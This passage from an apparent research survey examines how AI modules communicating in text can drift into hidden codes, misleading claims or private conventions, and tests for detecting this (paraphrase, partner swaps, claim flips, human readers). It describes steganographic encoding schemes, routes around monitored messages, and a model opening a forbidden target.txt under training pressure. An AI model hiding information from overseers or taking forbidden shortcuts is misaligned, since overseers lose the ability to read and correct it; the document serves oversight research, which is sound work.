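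Both repairs fail against the harder counterexample. Many possible worlds fit a given video. The reporter picks one that a person would find believable, answers every question as if that world were real, and uses the choice of world as the code. Suppose the thief could have entered by four routes, at eight different times, with or without an accomplice. That gives 64 internally consistent stories, so the choice of story can carry six bits.

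The simplest case involves facts unconnected to the vault, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Trainers can avoid asking about those. But tampering breaks the link between events and the video, so wherever tampering is possible, the video also leaves many relevant details unsettled. The reporter can then choose its answers about those details, including whether anyone tampered at all, to suit its code.

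The Alignment Research Center considered it a substantial extra assumption about how badly things could go that a reporter could always find an efficient code of this kind, and it gave prizes to proposals that failed only under that assumption. Such a code would be worse for an overseer than one based on synonyms. When the code is in the wording, the answers can still be true even if the overseer misses it, whereas a story chosen for the message it encodes would misinform an overseer who believed it about what they had asked.

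*Note-Taking without Hidden Messages*, a follow-up to one of the contest entries, suggests using differences between models to remove hidden codes. Two separately trained models should agree on the ordinary meaning of words, but there is no reason for them to develop the same hidden convention. The proposed method would penalise any part of a message that the other model, or an earlier copy of the same model, would be unlikely to write. Training the two models to communicate with each other would help only for a while, because they would come to share a code. The post reports no experiment, and a footnote acknowledges that some ways of hiding information may be natural enough that both models would find them.

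### A bottleneck of questions and answers

Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar won a prize for a version that builds the question-and-answer exchange into the predictor. One network, the reporter, receives the observations and answers questions about them. A second network asks the questions and must predict the rest of the video from the answers. It gets information about the scene only through this exchange, much as information from a pupil's record had to pass through the summary in Berthon and van der Schaar's experiment.

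A human simulator would lead to worse forecasts here because it discards whatever people fail to notice. This holds only if the training videos include some that people do not understand well enough to forecast. Both networks learn from the forecasting error, and the reporter also learns from human answers so that its language stays close to normal. The finished system takes no actions, but people could use the reporter when searching for plans with good outcomes.

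The three researchers identified two ways it could fail. The reporter could hide information in its answers, or it could remain a human simulator if the second network asked basic questions such as "What was the input?" and worked everything out from the reply. They proposed penalising long answers, high-entropy answers (those that vary unpredictably), and questions or answers that another network could tell apart from human ones. These penalties could make the forecasts worse, though perhaps not by much if a short answer such as "yes, the diamond is in the room" contains most of the relevant information.

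The entropy penalty relies on a code varying more than the truth does. If the plain answer would always be "Yes" but the reporter uses "Yes" and "Yes, it is" equally often, the variation adds one bit of entropy. With a penalty of 0.1 per bit, the code is worth using only if it improves the forecasting score by more than 0.1.

However, the penalty also applies to honest variation. If the true answer is "no" one time in ten, answering honestly incurs a penalty of about 0.05, so a strong enough penalty favours a reporter that always answers "yes". A reporter could also keep the same proportion of "no" answers but use them to signal something else, and the penalty would not change. The penalty therefore limits how much information the answers carry but does not ensure that they are honest. Its proposers agreed that it would not solve the general problem, including the harder counterexample.

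### When the reader cannot learn

In these schemes, a code gets its meaning because the auxiliary learns from the reporter's answers. The contest left open what would happen if the auxiliary were frozen.

Freezing the language model would rule out the most common version of the proposal, because a model that has never learned how a predictor's activations relate to English cannot guess them from a description. In natural-language autoencoders, a modern relative of the proposal, one model describes activations in words and another reconstructs them. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes these autoencoders as relying on joint training. A frozen model would still work for other tasks, such as using the sentence "the thief is on the roof" to decide which camera to check.

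Freezing the partner also removes most of the module's reward for using an arbitrary code. If the partner does the same thing after "Yes" and "Yes, it is", the module gains nothing by choosing between them. It also gains nothing from a false story in which the thief's arrival time encodes the colour of the getaway car, unless the partner already knows that convention.

Freezing the partner has no effect on answers disguised as advice, because the partner understands "parser.py for example" without any training. It only partly limits claims that people cannot check. The module cannot give these claims a new meaning, but it can use the way the partner ordinarily responds to them. For example, a partner told that the programmer was in a hurry may look for careless slips. If the fault is one, the module is rewarded for the claim whether or not it was true.

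### Ten choices of wording

If a message contains ten places where the module can choose between two synonyms, it has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, versions with the same ordinary meaning. The choices can therefore carry at most 10 bits, enough to identify one file out of a thousand. A partner that behaves the same way for all 1,024 versions receives none of those bits, and one that responds to only two of the choices receives at most two bits.

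Real partners may respond weakly to many word choices. Suppose one synonym shifts the odds that the partner opens the first of two files from even to 3 to 2, or 60 per cent. Each such synonym would look almost harmless on its own, but if ten push the same way and their effects multiply, the odds become about 58 to 1, and the partner opens the first file 98 per cent of the time.

The module still has to discover these effects from the reward. Telling a 60 per cent success rate from a 50 per cent one takes roughly 200 trials of each wording, even if nothing else changes. In real training, other parts of the message also vary, which makes a small effect harder to find. A frozen partner therefore does protect against codes in wording, but the extent depends on what the partner already responds to.

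### Explainers that encode the answer

An experiment with picture classifiers shows how much it matters whether the reader learns. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) studies systems that explain a classification by highlighting part of the input. A selector sees the whole input and highlights a few features, such as pixels, and a predictor guesses the label from those features alone. If the guess is right, the highlighted features are supposed to be the ones that matter. Two existing methods, L2X and INVASE, train the selector and predictor together.

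On pictures of handwritten digits, L2X reached 96.0 per cent accuracy with a single highlighted pixel. The value of one pixel gives almost no information about which digit is shown. The selector had classified the picture itself and passed the result to the predictor through the pixel's position. A 28-by-28 picture has 784 possible positions, enough to encode 9.6 bits, and identifying one of ten digits takes only 3.3 bits.

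*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) gives a formal test for this. A selector leaks the label if knowing that it made the selection changes the probability of the label, beyond what the highlighted values indicate:

p(label | highlighted values, this selector chose them) ≠ p(label | highlighted values)

To detect the codes, Jethani and colleagues trained an evaluator on randomly highlighted pixels. It learned what the pixels ordinarily indicate but was not trained on the selector's choices. Their new method, REAL-X, trains its predictor the same way. BASE-X, a comparison method, uses the same optimisation as REAL-X but trains the selector and predictor together.

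| Method | What the predictor learned from | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | The selector's choices | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | The selector's choices | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | The selector's choices | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | Random choices | 93.8% | 86.7% |

The evaluator did hardly better than guessing when given the one-pixel code. REAL-X lost seven points, perhaps because its selector had adapted to quirks of its own predictor, but the jointly trained methods all lost more than 35.

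REAL-X normally trains its selector and predictor in the same run, though the selector's choices never influence the predictor. The team also tried fully training the predictor before the selector, as in the frozen-model setup. On three artificial datasets, the evaluator's scores for the two versions differed by at most 0.004 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

A proof in the same paper shows that a preference for short explanations can encourage a selector to encode the label in its choice of features. The proof assumes that the input fully determines the label, that there are at least as many features as labels, and that each highlighted feature adds a penalty. Under joint training, the best selector then highlights at most one feature and encodes the label in its position. A length penalty on text messages could have a similar effect when the partner is also learning.

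Joint training can also hide a feature that determines which other features matter. The team gives the example of troponin, a blood test for heart injury. If the result is abnormal, heart imaging may be the best guide to a patient's risk of death, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be. When the selector highlights imaging for patients with abnormal results and the X-ray for the rest, the predictor can learn this pattern and no longer needs the blood test. The selector can then leave the test out, so a doctor would never see the reason for the choice. In artificial data with this kind of feature, REAL-X always highlighted it, while the jointly trained methods did so in 24 to 62 per cent of cases.

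Two radiologists preferred the explanations without a code. They ranked the regions each method highlighted on 50 chest X-rays by whether they gave enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is best, and the other methods ranged from 2.29 to 3.57.

### What a separately trained reader still accepts

These results favour a frozen partner, but its earlier training matters too. The obvious candidate, the original classifier, learned from whole pictures, and Jethani and colleagues point out that a picture with most of its pixels hidden is unlike anything in that training. *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023) also reports that encoding is very common under joint training, while a classifier trained on natural data can respond to artifacts in masked pictures. The predictor in REAL-X largely avoids both problems because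 it learns only from random selections, not from the selector's choices. The equivalent for a text module would be a partner trained on a wide variety of messages written without the module.

An evaluator of the kind that Jethani and colleagues proposed can still miss explanations that encode the predicted label. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) tested such an evaluator on film reviews. The explanations consisted of words from the review that tend to go with the label a model had predicted, regardless of how the model reached it. At lengths from 10 to 100 tokens, they scored well enough to escape detection as codes. A word such as "dreadful" suggests a bad review to any reader, so it can convey the label without a private convention, but its inclusion does not show that the model relied on it.

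Leaving things out can have a similar effect. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that an explanation method with access to the predicted answer can omit evidence against that answer and make it appear too likely. An adviser could do this by listing only the signs that point to parser.py. Language models can also produce such explanations. *Explanations That Reveal All Through the Definition of Encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) reports encoding in explanations that a language model generated for one task.

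### Photographs hidden in maps

An older example shows how much information a message can hide while looking normal. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained one network to turn aerial photographs into maps and another to turn maps back into photographs. They trained the two together on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps, rewarding both networks for realistic images and the second for recovering the original photograph from the first network's map.

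The recovered photographs contained details that weren't visible in the maps. In one case, a pattern of black dots on a white roof reappeared exactly, although that part of the map looked solid grey. The first network had encoded the details in faint variations between neighbouring pixels. Adding random noise of about three brightness levels out of 256 to the map changed the recovered photograph about as much as stronger noise did, and ordinary JPEG compression made the details unrecoverable.

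A map leaves out much of what a photograph shows, such as the colours of roofs, so the first network could not earn the full reward for perfect recovery without hiding extra details in the map. Chu and colleagues suggested adding a fourth channel to the image, where the network could store those details openly. A text module could face similar pressure to hide information if its format were too short for everything its partner needed.

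The experiment also helps separate what a reader already responds to from what it learns. Chu and colleagues held the second network fixed and searched for small changes to a map that would make the network produce a chosen photograph. They found that changes too faint to see were enough to turn almost any map into almost any photograph. During the original training, however, the necessary changes became smaller, which suggests that the network was becoming more sensitive to the hidden signal.

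Freezing the network would have stopped that growth but not removed the existing sensitivity. It is unclear how sensitive a network would have been without any joint training. The search also used the network's weights and could adjust pixels by tiny amounts. A module that writes text and learns only from a score can do neither. Researchers have since trained language models to hide information in ordinary-looking text for another model that was also learning.

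### Conventions from context

Unlike the picture networks, a frozen language model can pick up a convention from patterns in the text it is given, without any change to its weights. Suppose an adviser writes several messages during a repair, and the partner can see the earlier ones and their results. If "begin" has preceded a fault in parser.py three times and "start" has preceded faults elsewhere, the partner may come to act on the difference. The code would then exist only in that conversation, and someone who read only the latest message could not notice it.

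Training would still have to reward the module over several messages for setting up such a pattern. Learning to do this is harder than finding a single useful phrase. Stating the convention openly would make it easier, but an overseer could then read it.

Another proposal in the contest closely resembles the case where nobody has trained the partner to understand a code. The predictor would hand some of its work to a separate AI that reasons about the world in human terms, possibly much better than people do. The reporter would describe the situation to this AI and translate its conclusions back for the predictor. The hope was that the AI's work would help the predictor only if the reporter's description was honest.

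The Alignment Research Center answered with a counterexample. The reporter could describe a room where a computer in the corner is running exactly the calculation the predictor needs, and where what happens next depends on the computer's output. The separate AI would have to do the calculation to predict what happens. It would read every sentence in its ordinary sense, without a private code, but the description would have almost no connection with the real room. A frozen language model could be used in the same way, because it would only need to understand the story and reason about it.

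## How drift can be detected

The reward doesn't measure how a person would read the messages, so experimenters need separate tests to detect drift. They can score the messages for fluency, give them to a different partner, paraphrase them before delivery, change a single claim in them, or ask a person to act on them. Each test detects some kinds of drift and misses others.

All of these tests need a baseline, because an adviser's messages that fail a test after training may have failed it just as badly before. The natural baseline is the untrained module, given the same inputs and instructions. Testing several checkpoints (copies of the module saved during training) also shows when a change began and whether it is still growing.

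### Fluency under an independent language model

The easiest test is to run the messages through a language model that took no part in the training and average the log probability per token. A clear fall from the untrained module's score indicates structural drift. The 2020 captioner whose output collapsed into "camping camping" would have failed this test.

The scoring model should not be the reference model used in the KL penalty. That penalty already pushes the module towards text that is probable under the reference model, so a good score from the same model would partly reflect the training objective.

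Misleading messages such as "about twelve words" can score high on fluency, while terse but clear ones such as the grep instruction can score low. An average score can also hide a few garbled messages among thousands of normal ones, so the lowest-scoring messages are worth reading as well.

### Partner swap and retained gain

The useful figure from a partner swap is the retained gain, which compares the improvement over a baseline with the new partner and with the training partner:

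retained gain = (S_new − B_new) / (S_train − B_train)

S is a partner's score with the messages, and B is its baseline, either its score without them or the score expected from chance. At 100 per cent, the messages help the new partner as much as the old one. At zero they do not help it, and below zero they harm it.

Several experiments described earlier give enough figures to calculate it:

| Messages | Baseline | Gain with training partner | Gain with new partner | Retained gain |
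|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes game, about 51,000 tokens | Chance (33.3%) | 60.7 | 2.7 | 4% |
| Shapes game, 15 tokens | Chance (33.3%) | 56.7 | 46.7 | 82% |
| Learned two-token prompts for film reviews | Chance (50%) | 38.1 | 37.8 | 99% |
| Tax advice | Partner alone | 12.0 | 18.4 | 153% |
| Translation advice | Partner alone | 12.7 | 1.6 | 13% |

In the shapes game, the measure clearly separates the speaker that had learned a code for one listener from the speaker restricted to words from the captions.

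The 13 per cent for translation is harder to interpret, because Asawa and colleagues attribute the small gain partly to GPT-5 having limited room to improve. The advice closed 69 per cent of the gap between GPT-4o mini's score and the human expert's score of 51.6, and 30 per cent of the gap for GPT-5. By this measure, the retained gain is about 43 per cent. This figure is also rough, because the expert's score is not the maximum possible, but it shows how much of the apparent loss could be due to GPT-5 already being stronger.

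The retained gain also depends on the units used. On the software task, the adviser saved Gemini 2.5 Flash 4.7 steps and Gemini 3 Pro 5.4, so the retained gain measured in steps is 115 per cent. Measured as a percentage of each model's usual number of steps, the savings were 24.6 and 17.0 per cent, so the retained gain is 69 per cent.

Chance can be too generous a baseline when the module could already write useful messages before training. In the picture game of Lazaridou and colleagues, the fixed listener picked the right picture for 73 per cent of the untrained captioner's messages, and people did so for 78 per cent. After the captioner was trained against that listener with a KL penalty, the listener scored 81 per cent and people scored 75. People's gain over chance was then 81 per cent of the listener's. But compared with their scores before training, the listener gained eight points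 and people lost three, so none of the improvement reached people. The three-point fall could be noise, but measuring from chance still counts the captioner's existing ability as a gain from training.

### How many cases a swap needs

Suppose a partner succeeds in 80 per cent of cases and the experimenter wants to detect a fall to 70 per cent with a new partner. The usual approximation for the number of cases in each arm is

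n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real fall from p₁ to p₂. With p₁ = 0.80 and p₂ = 0.70, the result is 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290 cases per arm. Detecting a fall from 80 to 75 per cent requires about 1,090 cases per arm.

By the same formula, the tax test, with 25 cases per arm, can reliably detect only a fall of about 36 points or more from 80 per cent. The retained gain is even less certain, because it divides one noisy difference by another. If each tax case counts once and the arms are independent, the 12-point gain in the denominator has a standard error of about 13 points. The retained gain of 153 per cent is encouraging but compatible with a very wide range of true values.

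Sending the same messages to both partners reduces the number of messages needed, because only the cases where the partners differ affect the comparison. If the old partner succeeds and the new one fails on 12 per cent of messages, and the reverse happens on 2 per cent, about 110 messages are enough to detect the ten-point fall in the success rate.

### Why transfer does not prove legibility

Deng and colleagues' film-review prompts kept 99 per cent of their gain on a second model, although no person would write them. If a module still works when the frozen model is replaced with another, its success does not depend on a quirk unique to the first model, but it may depend on one that both models share.

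Even when the messages are in ordinary English, they may transfer for reasons that have little to do with a reader following them. *Reasoning that Travels* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave the written reasoning of three models to four weaker ones, splitting each piece into ten parts and revealing one more part at a time. At each stage, the weaker model either had to answer immediately or could continue reasoning first.

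With the complete text, the weaker models nearly matched the writers. Averaged over all pairs and both ways of answering, the remaining gap was 0.17 percentage points on AIME (competition mathematics), 0.46 on MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions from many subjects) and 3.63 on ZebraLogic (logic puzzles). In a partner swap that measured only final scores, this would count as almost complete transfer.

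When the weaker models were given partial texts and had to answer AIME problems immediately, 94.5 per cent of their first correct answers came at or after the point where the text stated the answer, so they could have copied the number without following the steps. On MMLU-Pro, 64.4 per cent of first correct answers came before the text stated the answer, and the weaker models already differed from one another when they had seen none of the reasoning. Much of their success there probably came from their own knowledge.

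When the weaker models could continue reasoning, 88.1 per cent of their first correct answers on AIME came before the stated answer, so partial reasoning often helped. Because the writers had not been trained to be useful to these readers, none of these explanations for transfer depends on drift.

A fair swap should therefore include two extra conditions. In the first, the new partner attempts the task without a message, which measures its own competence. In the second, it receives a message that stops before the answer. If the gain over the first condition disappears in the second, the partner may simply have copied the answer from the full message.

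### Why failed transfer does not prove a code

A module that writes plainly can still lose its gain when its partner is swapped for another. The new partner may have little room to improve, or it may be too weak to carry out a good plan. The messages may also suit a real trait of the first partner. For example, a speaker might name colours because a rival listener sees only grey. It loses that advantage when the rival can see colour, even though its colour words keep their ordinary meaning.

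An experimenter can separate these cases by giving both partners plain messages written by people. If the new partner also does badly with those, the problem probably lies with the partner or the task. If it uses people's messages well and fails only with the module's, the more likely explanation is that the module tailored its messages to the first partner. The tailoring could still be harmless, and to find out, the experimenter has to test which features of the messages produce the effect.

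### Natural-language autoencoders

Most of the recent evidence about such tests comes from natural-language autoencoders, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses to examine the inside of a language model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the method, which starts with the activation (the network's internal numbers) at one layer for one token.

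One model, the verbalizer, receives the activation in place of a word in its prompt and describes it in a few short paragraphs. A second model, the reconstructor, reads only that text and tries to produce the original activation. Training reduces the squared distance between the two:

L = E[ ‖h − r(m)‖² ], where the verbalizer draws m after receiving h

Here h is the activation, m is the text and r(m) is the reconstruction. The team reports quality as the fraction of variance explained, 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖², where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always produced the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The versions for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

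The verbalizer is a module in the sense used here, and the reconstructor is its partner. The model under study stays frozen, but the reconstructor learns from the verbalizer's latest texts on every batch. The two are therefore co-trained and could in principle develop a private code.

Two safeguards help keep the text in ordinary English. Both models first learn from summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote, and a KL penalty then limits how far the verbalizer moves from that style. In some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled while the reconstruction score kept rising, so anyone watching only that score would have thought the runs were going well.

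### Paraphrase before delivery

In one test, another model paraphrases each message, and the partner reads only the paraphrase. If this lowers the partner's performance much more with the trained module's messages than with the untrained module's, the trained module's exact wording was probably carrying something beyond the meaning of the messages.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the verbalizer's texts, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Each change lowered the reconstruction score only slightly, and this drop did not grow during training. Shortening the texts to two or three sentences lowered the score much more, but this also removed information, so the larger drop is not evidence of a code.

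Dingeto (2026) ran a similar test in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, using a publicly released verbalizer and reconstructor for the open model Qwen2.5-7B. The original texts scored 0.84, on a scale where 0 means that reconstructions match the right activations no better than the wrong ones.

| Change to the text | Share of the score kept |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 89% |
| Synonyms substituted | 83% |
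| Function words (such as "the" and "of") masked | 85% |
| Words shuffled | 37% |
| Content words masked | 4% |

This reconstructor depends mainly on what the content words mean. A code based on particular synonyms or function words would show the opposite pattern.

The paraphrase test cannot detect anything conveyed by a message's ordinary meaning, because paraphrasing preserves it. A paraphraser would turn "about twelve words" into "roughly a dozen words", and a partner that writes too little would still produce about ten. The paraphraser would also keep the filename in "parser.py for example" and the details of a false but consistent story.

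A light paraphrase can also leave much of a wording code in place. In the earlier example, ten synonyms together led the partner to the right file 98 per cent of the time. If the paraphraser replaces five of them with neutral words, the other five still lead the partner there 88 per cent of the time. An experimenter should therefore measure how many of the original words remain after paraphrasing.

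### Flipping one claim

A more precise test replaces one claim in the message with a false one and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, if the adviser's message places the fault in parser.py, the test changes that to lexer.py. The change in the partner's performance shows how much it relied on that claim.

The result is more informative if the experimenter also knows whether the original claim was true. A partner that relies on true claims is using the message as a person would. A false claim that doesn't affect the partner can still deceive an overseer, as when the adviser invented Alex's "preference for detailed analysis". If the partner relies on a false claim, the module may be exploiting the partner or using a code. One example is telling the partner "twelve words" when the user wants ten, because correcting the number would lower the reward.

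Dingeto flipped 1,517 specific claims from the released verbalizer. Only 2.1 per cent of the flips lowered the reconstruction score enough to count at the middle of three thresholds, and 4.2 per cent did at the loosest. For most specific details, a false version would have scored about as well. These percentages are lower bounds because the test is not very sensitive. In a control with a topic known to be present in the activation, it recovered that topic only 28 per cent of the time.

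Poor editing can produce the opposite error. Two models wrote edits for the audit. One changed only the intended claim in 68.4 per cent of cases, and the other did so in 99.3 per cent. The faulty edits mostly rewrote nearby text as well, which made the reconstructor appear to rely on claims roughly seven times as often. Repetition can also hide reliance. If a message names parser.py twice and the experimenter changes only one mention, the partner may follow the other.

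Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims instead of reversing them. Removing true claims hurt reconstruction more than removing false ones, and removing false claims related to the topic hurt it more than removing unrelated false claims. The pattern held on average but was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

### Private codes in invented stories

Dingeto also built a setting where the truth of every claim was known. Small networks learned from 120,000 stories, each made by filling in a template with details such as a character's name, a place and an object. A verbalizer then described an activation taken from a point in a story before the text mentioned the character's later activity.

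In one example, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The verbalizer wrote that she was at a market with a mirror and would go on to paint, and this text scored 0.94. Flipping the correct name, "Mia", lowered the score by only 0.01, whereas flipping "market", "mirror" or "paint" lowered it by 0.10 to 0.14. The network could not have had information about the later activity at that point, so "paint" was carrying some other information to the reconstructor.

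False wording of this kind appeared in all five standard runs. Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with an independent one that had never been trained on the verbalizer's output. The rate at which reconstruction depended on the code wording fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. Reconstruction still depended on the true claims, which makes it unlikely that the new reconstructor was simply worse. An independent reconstructor trained on differently phrased descriptions gave similar results.

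This partner swap has a good control, because true and false claims go to the same new reader. It is strong evidence that private codes can develop in this setting without anyone rewarding them directly. But it is the work of one author with small networks and artificial stories. The template also made the verbalizer name an activity even when the activation contained none, and in those cases the activity word could carry other information.

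There is less evidence of such codes in larger models. The released verbalizer kept most of its score when its text was paraphrased, and Anthropic found little sign of a code in its own versions. Co-training makes such codes possible, but these results do not show that they are common. A frozen partner could not have learned Dingeto's codes, although it might still respond to odd wording in ways it learned before it was frozen.

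### Identifying an activation and describing it truly

A text can be false even if it contains no private code. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that successful reconstruction shows only that a text identifies an activation. In their example, a text says that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation, and the second, about what the state does, can be false without lowering the reconstruction score.

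The argument is conceptual and includes no new experiment, but the claim-flip results are consistent with it. It also applies to an adviser, whose reward does not depend on any claim that the partner ignores.

One reply is that the words can have causal effects. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description of a planned rhyme, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" and adjusting related words. They then altered the model's activation using the difference between the reconstructions from the original and edited descriptions. The model changed its rhyme about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that the words can move the reconstruction, but they object that the score rewards this effect without checking the description. In the rhyme experiment, the evidence came from how the model behaved after its activation was altered.

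The texts do contain real information. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied verbalizers trained on the original models to versions that had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. On identical prompts that contained none of the secret words, the texts named the right word at 12 to 25 per cent of positions and another model's word at no more than 2.8 per cent. A verbalizer that only restated the prompt could not have produced this difference.

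*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) measured how precisely such texts discriminate, using one released pair. The reconstructor ranked the text for the right activation above texts for other activations in all 320 comparisons. It ranked the original text above a fluent version with one claim made false only 60.2 per cent of the time. This estimate comes from 35 cases and has a standard error of 6.7 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 47 to 73 per cent, which includes chance.

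That experiment assumes that the verbalizer's original text is true. Verbalizers often get details wrong, and if the replaced claim was already false, neither version should be favoured, which would pull the result towards 50 per cent. The same work tested for a private code by having an uninvolved model rewrite the texts. Rewriting moved the result only 2.1 per cent of the way towards the result for another activation's text, so private wording is unlikely to explain the weak discrimination.

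### A person who acts on the message

The most direct way to test legibility is to have a person read the message and then either do the task or predict what the partner will do. The person should otherwise have the same information as the partner, and a comparison group should attempt the same thing without the message.

This test can detect fluent exploitation, such as "about twelve words", and codes that leave the surface meaning intact, such as "Mike has a hat".

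Averages can hide differences between people and the partner, so the experimenter should compare their actions case by case. A person may also fail the task despite a perfectly clear plan because, unlike the partner, they cannot write the program it describes. In that case, it is fairer to ask the person to predict what the partner will do, such as which file it will open first.

This test does not catch a false message that misleads a person and the partner in the same way, like the one about the invented examiner, so the facts in a message need a separate check.

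Replacing the person with a language model makes the test cheaper, but that model may share the partner's habits. It is useful for choosing which messages people should examine, but less useful as final evidence that people can read them.

### Tests during training

Results from one checkpoint may not hold at a later one. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, followed 12 training runs on Qwen3-8B for 500 rounds. In the first 100 rounds, scores on all their tests of the verbalizer's usefulness improved sharply. After that, the verbalizer's texts became less likely to mention a plausible method behind a mental calculation, and less useful for working out when a book was written, even though the reconstruction reward kept rising. Recovery of secret words, however, improved for most of the training.

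They suggest that the verbalizer may drop information that helps an auditor in favor of information that helps reconstruction more. An adviser could similarly drop an explanation that people need but its partner does not.

Different kinds of drift can also develop at different rates. In the training runs of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, writing quality fell steadily, the share of false claims stayed roughly flat, and the loss from paraphrasing did not grow. A single readability score would have hidden these differences.

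Frequent testing also produces false alarms. Running five tests at each of ten checkpoints gives 50 comparisons, and about two or three of them would look significant at the 5 per cent level even if nothing had changed. A steady trend across checkpoints, or a bad result that recurs on fresh cases, is stronger evidence of drift than a single bad result.

A test becomes less informative once engineers use it as a reward. Dingeto rewarded a verbalizer for making claims that the reconstructor relied on. The measured reward rose because the verbalizer packaged its sentences differently, but an independent audit found no improvement in the claims. Bazzani and Mossing made claims more accurate by rewarding true ones and penalising false ones for only the last 50 rounds. When they applied the same supervision throughout training, the texts became vague and full of hedges. At least one test should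 therefore stay out of the training objective.

### From results to diagnosis

Combinations of results narrow down the cause of drift, but no single result identifies it. In this table, "gain" means the improvement over the untrained module or another suitable baseline.

| Pattern of results | Likely diagnosis | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency is steady, the gain survives a swap and a paraphrase, and people predict the partner's actions well | Ordinary useful messages | Check the facts and flip the main claims |
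| Fluency falls, the gain survives a swap, and people cannot use the messages | Odd responses that several models share | Try a partner from a different model family |
| Fluency falls, and a swap or paraphrase removes most of the gain | Accidental responses of one partner, or a private code if the partner was also learning | Give both partners plain messages written by people |
| Fluency is steady, the gain survives a paraphrase but not a swap, and people expect a different action from the one the partner takes | Fluent exploitation of one partner's habit | Correct the suspect claim and see whether the reward falls |
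| Fluency is steady, a paraphrase removes much of the gain, and the partner gets more from the message than people do | A code in the choice of words | Paraphrase the untrained module's messages and compare the loss |
| Fluency is steady, the gain falls after a swap, and people predict the first partner's actions well | Harmless tailoring, little headroom or a weak new partner | Measure the new partner alone and with messages written by people |
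| The gain survives a swap but disappears when the message stops before the answer | The module is handing over the answer | Hide the answer and test whether the rest of the message helps |
| Flipping a false claim has no effect on the partner | A false claim that the reward does not penalise, or a test that is too insensitive | Repeat the test with a claim on which the partner is known to rely |

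## What it means for oversight

The case for supervising an AI system by reading the messages between its parts rests on four premises:

1. The module affects the outcome only through its messages.
2. The overseer sees every message.
3. Each message means to the overseer what it means to the partner.
4. Any harmful influence shows in that meaning.

If all four premises are true, an attentive overseer will notice when the module does harm. Freezing the partner mainly supports the premise about shared meaning, because a frozen partner cannot learn a new way of reading. The other three depend on how engineers build the system and on what the overseer can judge.

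### Routes around the message

In the reward formula, the module affects the outcome only through the message m. Freezing the partner rules out a second way that exists in co-training, where the module's messages also become the partner's training data and can change how the partner responds to everything else.

The surrounding software can give an adviser more ways to communicate with its partner. An adviser with permission to edit files could leave a comment in the code for its partner to read later, and someone who reads only the official messages would never see it. An adviser that decides when to speak can also convey something by staying silent. A module without tools, whose text goes straight into the partner's prompt, has few such channels.

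Where modules do have tools, engineers have to look for these routes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a test in which teams of the company's strongest models try to escape their closed environment, reach the internet or contact agents they should be isolated from.

### Messages that nobody reads

Text is easier for an overseer to read than vectors, but much of it can still go unread. The training run whose cost Asawa and colleagues estimated would produce 32,000 pieces of advice. Reading them all would take 533 hours at a minute each. If ten of them are harmful and people read a random 1 per cent, they have about a 10 per cent chance of seeing any of the ten.

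Companies therefore give most of the reading to other models. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a layered system in which detectors first look for patterns in a model's internal activity. Reviewer models then read its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the whole transcript to decide whether a person should step in. This covers far more text than people could, but a reviewer that shares the partner's habits may miss the same things.

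An overseer also needs a complete record. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, OpenAI recommends keeping agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can overwrite.

Models may do some of their reasoning without text. Fortune (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, uses looped Transformers, a design that passes a model's internal state through the same layers repeatedly. The experts who objected were worried less about Astra than that other companies might extend the technique until people could not follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard. Astra's loops are inside a single model, but engineers who connect a module to a partner face a similar choice between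 text and vectors.

### Reading as the partner reads

A frozen partner keeps whatever odd responses it had before training, but an overseer can learn some of them. Someone who has often seen the partner write eight words when asked for ten will understand why the module asks for twelve to get ten. That knowledge stays correct as long as the partner is frozen, but if the partner is co-trained, it can go out of date during the run without the overseer noticing.

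This helps only with habits the overseer has already found. The overseer also has to think about the partner while reading, which is harder than judging whether a sentence sounds reasonable.

### Harmful advice in plain words

A message can mean the same thing to everyone and still recommend something harmful. Training favours such a message whenever the harmful course scores better. An experiment from Goodfire, an interpretability company, shows how quickly a task reward can select a forbidden shortcut. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3.5-9B on a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The instructions told the model not to read target.txt, which contained the target. Within ten updates of ordinary training, the share of attempts in which the model opened the file rose from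 about 15 to 100 per cent.

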